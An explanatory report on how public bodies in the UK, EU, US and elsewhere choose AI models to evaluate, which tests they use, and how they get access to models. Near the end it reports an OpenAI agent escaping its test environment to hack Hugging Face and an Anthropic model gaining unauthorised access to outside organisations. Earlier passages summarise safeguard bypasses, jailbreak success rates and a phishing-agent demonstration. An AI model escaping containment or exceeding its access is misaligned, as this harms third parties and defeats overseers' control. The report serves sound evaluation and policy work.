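# How public bodies evaluate AI models: choosing models, benchmarks and the role of deployers

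## What is a public evaluation of an AI model, and who carries it out?

A public evaluation is a test of an AI model that a government body runs or commissions. This testing body may be a regulator with legal powers over the companies whose models it tests, or a research office that companies work with voluntarily. Britain launched one of the first specialist testing bodies in November 2023, and the United States, the European Union, Singapore and several other governments now have their own. Officials use the results to decide whether a model belongs in a legal category, whether its maker has complied with the law, whether ministers should be concerned about it, and whether a public agency should buy it.

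### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

A hospital might put a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about symptoms and appointments. The chatbot uses a model, which is a network that a company has trained on a very large amount of text and that produces an answer when given a question. The hospital adds written instructions (for instance, never to recommend a dose), a tool that searches its own leaflets, a filter that blocks certain answers, and a chat window. Patients use the model only as part of a system, which consists of the model and these additions.

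The company that trained the model is the developer, which EU law calls the provider. The hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. Often a separate software vendor assembles the system, which can make it harder to tell who is responsible for a fault, but the hospital still offers the chatbot to patients.

A model's test results do not reliably apply to a system built on it. Suppose a testing body puts medical questions to the model alone and gets a dangerous dose in 2% of the answers. The hospital's filter might catch all of them. Or the model might answer every question correctly, while the hospital's chatbot still sends patients to a clinic that closed last year because nobody has updated the leaflets. A tester who looked only at the model would misjudge the chatbot in both cases. Even so, the laws and agreements that govern public evaluations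 mostly concern models and their developers, and hardly cover deployers such as hospitals.

### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. In an early example from the AI Safety Institute (2024), as the British testing body was then called, language models went from about 5% to 60% correct on 101 microbiology questions between 2021 and 2023. Benchmarks are easy to repeat because software can mark the answers. The marker is often another language model, according to *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

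In red-teaming, people with relevant expertise try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and get past its safeguards. When the British institute tried this with the firm Faculty AI before its 2023 launch summit, users got past the safeguards immediately with basic prompts and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods.

A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with whatever they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. The hospital could run one by giving sample cases to two groups of nurses, only one of which has the chatbot. Testing bodies mostly ask the question about harmful tasks, for example whether a novice gets further with a cyber-attack. Methods are still unsettled. The US standards agency NIST put out draft guidance only on 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),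 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", has been the US government's word for AI since September 2026.)

In an agent evaluation, evaluators give a model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach, then record how far it gets. In a 2023 demonstration by the research group METR, an agent had to steal a volunteer student's login details. It researched the student well and drafted a persuasive email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show what current agents can do.

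### Who runs the tests, and what they can do about a bad result

Among the main testing bodies, the EU AI Office stands out because it can make a developer cooperate. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, which can be used for many different purposes. *Article 92*, as presented in the Commission's guide to the Act, allows the office to evaluate such a model to check whether its provider is meeting its obligations, if the information the office has already demanded is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after its scientific panel has raised a formal alert. In both cases, it must first consult the European AI Board.

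The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that fails to give it. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before asking for access, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The evaluation is part of a legal procedure for supervision and enforcement, so the Commission can act on a bad result.

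The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of a government department, but it has worked with developers by agreement. In its 2024 account of its methods, it described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator. Leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models, and the institute planned to assess models before and after release. It gave developers feedback without vouching for its accuracy, took no responsibility for their release decisions, and did not aim to declare any system "safe". If it found something alarming, it could influence the response by telling the developer, ministers and foreign partners and by publishing part of what it found, but it relied on others to act.

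The American counterpart is a centre within NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick had described the idea in late May as a place where people could find out whether someone had checked a model, adding, "And we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

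The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), between 21 July and 24 November 2026. Bennet (2026) still used the old name on 21 July, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and by 24 November NIST was using CAISSI in its notice about uplift studies. The change most likely came in the weeks after 29 September, when President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that day. NIST last edited its main AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September. The new name did not change what the centre tests, because under the order SI is whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

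CAISSI works with developers under voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit covers unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". That last duty is an odd one to combine with testing, and it is a reason to look closely at the centre's methods when it reports on a foreign competitor.

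On 6 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements under which CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. CIO Dive reported that NIST later took the announcement down, though that alone does not show that the agreements lapsed. CAISI can publish a bad result or take it to other agencies, but its remit does not let it hold back a release. In July 2026 NIST also introduced a separate AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

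A different part of the US government handles classified testing of cyber abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director uses a classified benchmarking process and consults other officials before deciding. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and gave agencies 60 days to set up the process.

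The director decides whether to designate a model as a covered frontier model, but developers decide whether to submit a model and whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars reading this part as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. Designation can also work in a model's favour, because the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The hospital in the running example could therefore end up using a model because the NSA judged it highly capable.

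In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed safety standards with Trump. The standards are voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*), so they add no power to act on a bad test result.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) matter mainly for their work on shared methods. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is a forum, not a regulator, and evaluators don't have to follow its *Best Practice* guide. Singapore's institute hosts the guide on its website and takes part in the Network by agreement, but neither role gives it the power to sanction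 developers. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit focuses on the system, which is much closer to the hospital's chatbot than a model alone.

### Four uses of a result

The Network advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before anything else, because the purpose shapes every later decision, from which benchmark they choose to how they report the scores. The purpose also determines how good the evidence has to be.

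A warning to policymakers can rest on fairly weak evidence. Before the 2023 summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into separate tasks and compared language models' performance on each with that of experts. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. But the institute acknowledged that this conclusion rested on experts' judgement, with no baseline of people working without a model. The study is weak proof that models help attackers, but it is probably reason enough for ministers to pay attention and fund a better one, since a false alarm would waste some time and money while a missed danger could do much more harm.

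Buyers need a comparison of models that fits their own work. According to NIST, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation at the buying stage for a federal programme called USAi. A ranking of models could help such an agency draw up a shortlist, but it would help the hospital less. The Network's guide gives the example of a hiring tool, where the right measure depends on whether the employer is more worried about missing strong candidates or about having to review weak ones. The same problem is much more serious for the hospital, because a chatbot that never misses a possible heart attack will also send some healthy people to the emergency department, and no general score can determine how many of those visits are acceptable.

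Classification depends on whether a measurement crosses a threshold, so a small error near the threshold can change the result. One source of error is poor elicitation. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model to show its full ability, and if testers do it badly, a capable model can fall below the threshold. How much this matters depends on the consequences of the classification. An American developer whose model becomes a covered frontier model enters a voluntary arrangement. In the EU, a provider whose model counts as a systemic-risk model, because of its capabilities or reach, takes on extra legal duties and so has more reason to dispute the measurement.

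Tests need to be most rigorous when they are used to check compliance, at least where a penalty may follow. A company facing a penalty will look for flaws in the evidence, so the regulator needs to show that the test measured what the legal duty covers, that another team could repeat it, and that the result holds outside the laboratory. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already sets out similar expectations for model evaluations. They should be reproducible and have both external validity (the results hold under real conditions of use) and internal validity (roughly, the results come from the model and not from a fault in the set-up).

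This ordering is a rule of thumb. The evidence should be stronger when a wrong answer would do more harm or when somebody is more likely to challenge the result. A hospital buying a chatbot to sort patients with chest pain should want better evidence than an agency attaching a label with few consequences. A finding good enough to alert a minister to a possible problem can also be reused later in a purchasing decision or a draft rule, where its missing baseline matters much more.

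### Three choices that limit one another

Anyone designing a public evaluation has to choose which models to test, which tests are good enough for the decision at hand, and whether deployers should take part. These choices need to be made together because each one removes options from the others.

A testing body that wants early warning will choose models that developers have not yet released. No hospital is using these models yet, so there is no working chatbot to examine, and hospital staff can only say how they expect to use one. The thirty days of access under the American framework are enough to run many automated benchmarks, but probably not enough to recruit people for an uplift study, train them and measure how they do. The British institute said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, and a body that evaluates more models will have to rely more on tests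 that need few resources.

The choice of test can also exclude deployers. The NSA cannot show a hospital a classified benchmark and ask whether the tasks resemble its work. If a hospital does take part, the evaluation is more likely to cover models already on the market and to test the whole system. Such a test could reveal a lot about that hospital's chatbot, including problems such as out-of-date leaflets. It would reveal much less about which legal category the underlying model belongs in, because the next deployer will use the same model with different instructions and a different filter.

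## Which models do testing bodies choose, and by what criteria?

No testing body can examine every model, so each needs a way to choose. In February 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute said that it chose models by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities. Its inputs included the computing power used in training and how accessible the model was likely to be. The institute acknowledged that these were proxies and wanted better estimates in time, but testers can often get this information before they run any tests. Other bodies consider measured ability, the number of users or the developer's nationality, or wait until someone raises a concern. A model can qualify for testing under one of these criteria but not another.

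### Training compute

EU law uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify the largest models. According to *Article 51*, a page in the European Commission's guide to the AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" is a systemic-risk model, and the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception.

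A rule of thumb gives a good estimate of the number:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more.

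A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has an estimated training compute of 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the 10^25 threshold. A model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens has an estimated 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold, and would need about 45 trillion tokens to reach it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the second pair of figures for its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which is why the formula counts *active* parameters. Counting all of them would give 6.0 × 10^25 and put the model far above the threshold instead of far below it. DeepSeek built its later R1 and V3.1 models on V3. The further training added to the training compute, but probably not nearly enough to triple it. Both models were nonetheless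 capable enough for the US government's testing centre to evaluate them in 2025.

A threshold based on training compute misses models that perform well after a small training run and specialised models, such as those trained only on biological data. It also ignores the computing power a model uses to answer, even though letting a model work longer on a problem often improves the result. Conversely, an inefficient or outdated model stays above the threshold however poorly it performs.

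The rule still has advantages. A developer can calculate the compute while planning a training run, before anyone could run a benchmark, and the result doesn't depend on how skilfully somebody prompts the model. But developers of closed models often don't disclose their parameter and token counts, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed the threshold. The European Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. The United States had a compute threshold too, set at 10^26 operations in an executive order on AI that President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

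### EU designation below the line

The Commission can also designate individual models as systemic-risk models, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Recital 111* reserves this for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the threshold. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page shows that the Commission can also designate a model that its provider failed to report.

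Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should weigh:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
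- the number of registered end-users.

Most of these have nothing to do with the compute threshold, and the European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model like V3 could therefore be classified as a systemic-risk model if it worked well as an agent. Commission staff would have to notice the model, gather the evidence and defend the decision, whereas above 10^25 operations the provider has to come forward and argue for an exception. A provider that disagrees with the decision can ask for a reassessment, but the European Commission's *Article 52* requires new, detailed reasons and a wait of at least six months after the decision.

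It isn't clear whether the Commission has used this power yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), issued on 31 July, names no designated model, and a claim that the Commission designated three models in May 2026 remains unconfirmed. The Commission also says that providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

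### Measured capability

To choose the most capable models, a testing body has to judge their ability before testing them, usually from public benchmarks and the developers' own claims. This criterion is therefore not necessarily simpler to apply than counting operations.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the risk of relying on developers' claims. Z.ai, a developer in Beijing, had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of two versions of Anthropic's Claude model, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US testing centre now called CAISSI, tested the model on its own benchmark, whose tasks had not leaked into the training data, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for cyber-attacks, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. A testing body that screened models on Z.ai's figures would therefore have overestimated GLM-5.2's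 coding ability and had no information about its ability to carry out cyber-attacks.

A rough screen was good enough in this case because CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) at its release. A rough screen can identify a leading model fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell this way whether a mid-range model falls above or below a legal threshold.

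Executive Order 14409 makes measured capability a formal criterion for choosing models, but only for cyber abilities. The White House put the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the classified benchmarking process and gave NIST only a consulting role. Next, the NSA's director is to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies for the designation. If it does, the voluntary framework lets the developer help officials choose the trusted partners who will use the model first.

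The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order does not define "covered frontier model". An American developer therefore has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas a European provider can calculate whether its model is over the compute threshold. The Congressional Research Service also said coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The focus on cyber abilities is itself narrow, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not qualify.

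Although participation is voluntary, developers may find it hard to decline. The same briefing mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that wants to avoid a similar order may prefer to have officials look at its next model early.

An official said in early August that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News.

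By then a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objected that the large companies had read the rules while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. There may be a case for keeping the test questions secret, but there seems to be less reason to keep small developers from knowing how to submit a model or what happens after they do.

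### Accessibility and number of users

Accessibility was the British institute's other stand-in for risk in 2024, and it now matters most for open-weight models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why the institute tracks the strongest of them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. The institute measures how far these models trail the best closed ones so that defenders can estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards.

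In July 2026 the AI Security Institute put that gap at four to seven months for cyber abilities. In internal evaluations of models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months. So the institute had been testing open-weight models for some time before it published anything about the gap, and its published reports do not fully show which models it chooses.

The timing of a test matters. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when people could use the model but not yet download it.

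Testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it could break into small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so it probably overstates what the model could do against a well-run company. Even so, defenders had a few days' notice of this ability before the weights were released, after which nobody could withdraw it.

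Testing the safeguards of an open-weight model has limited value, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treated its measurement of how easily prompts alone could get harmful help from GLM-5.2 as a lower bound. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past the next version's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, and has an interest in that finding. But the finding is consistent with the government tests, in which neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to work on cyber exploits.

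Accessibility is of little use as a criterion for unreleased models, which hardly anyone can access but which may be the most capable. A testing body that gives accessibility a lot of weight will test these models late unless it has an agreement with the developer.

The number of users is a separate measure, found mainly in EU law. Besides the Annex XIII criteria, under the European Commission's recital, thresholds for high-impact capabilities could take into account how many people a model may affect. This can include a model with ordinary capabilities that is used by thousands of services, such as the one in the hospital's chatbot. If such a model gives slightly bad medical advice, it may harm more people than a far more capable model with few users.

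Choosing models by their number of users works much less well for misuse. One competent attacker is enough for a serious cyber-attack, and a new model has no users to count. Developers of open-weight models can count downloads but can't see how many people use each copy. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, even though it found that the model had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had in its first month.

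### National origin

All the standalone model assessments that CAISI has published since September 2025 are of Chinese models, judging by NIST's list of the centre's work.

| Date of evaluation or report | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
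| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |

This is a change from the centre's earlier practice. In December 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model before the model's full release to developers.

The official explanation is the centre's mandate, which includes assessing foreign models. Longterm Wiki, which hosts *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, elsewhere describes the centre as leading evaluations of "U.S. and adversary AI systems". The mandate explains why Chinese models are included, but not why American ones, which it also covers, are absent.

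A sceptic would say that the centre publishes what makes American companies look good. It has a duty to promote American interests abroad, and its reports repeatedly describe how far each Chinese model lags behind the US frontier. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking also measures how often the model's answers agree with "CCP talking points" (about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English). Buyers may find that useful, but someone designed the measure with Chinese models in mind.

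A more innocent explanation is that the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Other governments have picked the same ones. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan has no national stake in making American models look good. CAISI also credited Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with probably being harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

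Openness doesn't fully explain why CAISI devoted a report to Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The American gpt-oss was also open-weight and had far more downloads, but CAISI used it only as a point of comparison. On the two cyber benchmarks in CAISI's table, gpt-oss scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on one (49.5 against 40.0) and lower on the other (42.2 against 50.5). If accessibility, reach and cyber ability were the only criteria, the case for a report on gpt-oss would have been at least as strong.

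The centre tests American models quite thoroughly. For the GLM-5.2 report, it ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, a configuration unavailable to the public. This almost certainly required the developers' help. Most of what it publishes about these models is a row of scores beside a Chinese model's, and the joint report on Kimi K3 gives the best American results as an average without naming the models. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

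The new framework probably widens this difference. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test advanced American models before wider release, and the benchmark is classified. The US government therefore examines American models early and mostly in private, but Chinese models after release and in public. There are practical reasons for this, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model and an American one may insist on confidentiality. However, a hospital that used these reports to compare the two countries' models would know much more about the weaknesses of the Chinese ones, which wouldn't mean that the American ones have fewer.

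A model's country of origin is a weak proxy for risk. It may be relevant to hidden backdoors or censorship, but it doesn't indicate whether the model can design an exploit. Choosing models by origin mostly selects those whose developers have no agreement with the government doing the testing.

### Complaints and expert alerts

The last criterion is whether somebody has reported a problem. In the most developed version of this, the EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission announced the start of enforcement at the end of July 2026.

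The AI Office has opened several other channels. People who work with a provider can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build systems on someone else's model can report that model's provider. Anyone, including a hospital, can use a general complaint tool, but it covers only systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If a vendor built the hospital's chatbot on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the chatbot. The vendor could still complain to the AI Office about the model, but the hospital would have to persuade the vendor to do so or find another route.

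An alert or complaint can lead a testing body to evaluate a model that looks harmless on every other criterion. An employee may know that a provider left a bad result out of its documents, and a vendor may see a fault that appears only when thousands of people use the model. But someone has to notice the problem, know where to report it and be willing to do so. Problems that nobody can see from outside may go unreported, and the harm has often begun by the time a complaint arrives.

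A report does not automatically lead to a test, because the evaluation must still fit one of the two grounds in Article 92. The European Commission can check any general-purpose model for compliance, but it can investigate systemic risks only in a systemic-risk model. If the panel is worried about an efficient model below the compute threshold, the Commission may have to designate it as a systemic-risk model before the office can evaluate it for those risks. Under Regulation 2026/1755, as published on EUR-Lex, officials do not need to open formal proceedings for a fine before evaluating a model.

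The American order instead relies on developers' own requests, so it covers developers that want an answer or early cooperation and misses any that would rather not know the answer.

### Which mistake costs more

A testing body can waste effort on a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one. Suppose that a test costs £500,000, that a dangerous model would do £1 billion of damage, and that a warning would let developers and officials prevent a tenth of it. (These figures are invented.) The warning is then worth £100 million if the model is dangerous, so the test pays for itself if the chance of that is more than 0.5%:

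break-even probability = cost of the test ÷ (damage × share that a warning prevents)

With numbers like these, a testing body should be willing to examine many models that turn out to be harmless. The share of harm that a warning prevents is the hardest part to estimate, and it varies a lot between testing bodies. A regulator that can order a provider to fix a fault will usually prevent more than an institute that can only advise, so it has reason to test even models that are less likely to be dangerous. For an open-weight model, the share falls sharply on the day the weights come out, but not to zero, because companies can still repair the software that the model can attack.

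The calculation treats each test separately, but a testing body has a fixed number of staff, so the main drawback of testing a harmless model may be that a dangerous one has to wait. The Network's guide refers evaluators to an article in *Science* by Mougan and colleagues on setting priorities with limited resources.

A sensible way to stretch the budget is to screen many models cheaply and examine a few closely. The AI Safety Institute described a similar approach in 2024. It used automated question sets for a broad but shallow first check, and its expert red-teamers used the results to decide what to investigate further. If screening cost £10,000 per model, a testing body could screen 40 models for less than the price of one full test in the example above. It would need a fairly low threshold for closer examination, because a quick test with little elicitation will underrate some models.

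The case for including many models is weaker for legal classification than for testing. Testing a harmless model unnecessarily takes some of its developer's staff time, but if the Commission designates that model as a systemic-risk model, its provider has extra duties for at least six months and the Commission has to spend effort supervising it. It makes sense to require good evidence before designating a model, even though a suspicion is enough reason to test it.

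A testing body should also spend a small part of its budget on models that none of its criteria flagged, preferably chosen at random. If it tests only flagged models, it will learn how many of them are harmless but not how many dangerous models it missed. A handful of extra tests a year would not give a precise estimate, but finding two or three dangerous models among efficient ones below the compute threshold would be a good reason to move the threshold.

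## How does access to a model limit what can be tested?

A testing body can only test models it can access. It can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, but for a closed model it needs either the developer's agreement or a legal power to demand access. How it gets access affects how early it can test a model and how much of the model it can examine.

Testers could also open an account like any other customer. That would let them check the model the hospital's vendor is buying, but not much more. The developer's safeguards would stay on, its staff might be able to read the questions, and it might ban an account that kept asking about pathogens. Customers can't use a model before its release.

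### Downloading an open-weight model

Testers who have downloaded a model can test it without further help from its developer. They run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions. They can also remove its safeguards or train it further to find out what an attacker could make it do. Their copy doesn't change, so another team can repeat the test on the same model a year later.

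The drawback of relying on openly released weights is that testing can't begin until the model is public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, according to NIST, and CAISI's assessment followed in July, when anyone could already get a copy. To test such a model earlier, a government would need the developer to share it privately, as American companies do with their closed models.

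The White House's new review, set up under Executive Order 14409, may not close this gap. It will apply only to closed models, according to an Axios report relayed in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). If that is still the plan, the US government will review closed models before release, even though their developers can withdraw them later, but won't look at open models until after release, when nobody can withdraw them.

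### Voluntary agreements in the United States

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Such memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could presumably withhold a model without breaking the law.

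The work continued under President Trump. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described how CAISI had found security problems in both companies' systems. NIST did not mention renewing the agreements then, but by May 2026 the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the two partnerships "ongoing".

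NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated 5 May 2026, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, evaluation afterwards and work in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. NIST added that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, but had published reports on only a handful.

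NIST does not say in these announcements how many days the centre gets with a model, whether a developer can withhold a particular model, or who decides what to publish. These terms would matter most in a disagreement.

There is more public detail about the depth of access, mostly from a developer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to the company's ChatGPT Agent product and used it to learn how the system was built, before attacking the released version. UK AISI received:

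- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not made public
- versions of models with certain guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests.

OpenAI also switched off its account bans and some of its defences so the testers could probe individual parts of the system. Testers using a customer account would get none of this. OpenAI has an interest in making the relationship sound close and productive, but its list is specific enough that UK AISI could easily contradict it if it were wrong.

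### Compulsory access in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the EU's rules for compelling access to a model. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the introduction to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). To get access for an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission adopts a decision addressed to the provider. Article 2 of the regulation requires this decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including a deadline. The provider can ask for an extension but must give reasons.

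The decision may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could technically comply but still make testing impractical. For example, if testers wanted to ask 10,000 questions ten times each over a connection that returns one answer a minute, they would need 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days.

The Commission can ask for several levels of access:

- an application programming interface (API), the connection through which software sends questions to a model
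- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it.

Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. With the weights, testers could train the model to stop refusing. By inspecting the running system, they might see whether the model or a separate filter had blocked an answer. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a check on copyright paperwork would hardly justify demanding the weights.

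Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. This would probably rule out, for example, banning testers' accounts or capping their questions at a few hundred a day. Providers and testers could still disagree about which constraints "materially" impede an evaluation.

The Commission may require the provider to turn off any logging that could record the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider with a log of the test questions could train its next model on them, or fix only the failures they exposed and leave similar ones alone. Without the log, however, the provider loses a way to check the testers' account of what happened. NIST's announcements mention no similar term in the American agreements.

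No access decision under Article 2 was known by early December 2026, though the Commission could have adopted one without announcing it. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said this was the Commission's first use of its new enforcement powers.

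The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office sent the requests after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Such requests normally have to come before a compliance evaluation, so four months without a known access decision is only weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to make one.

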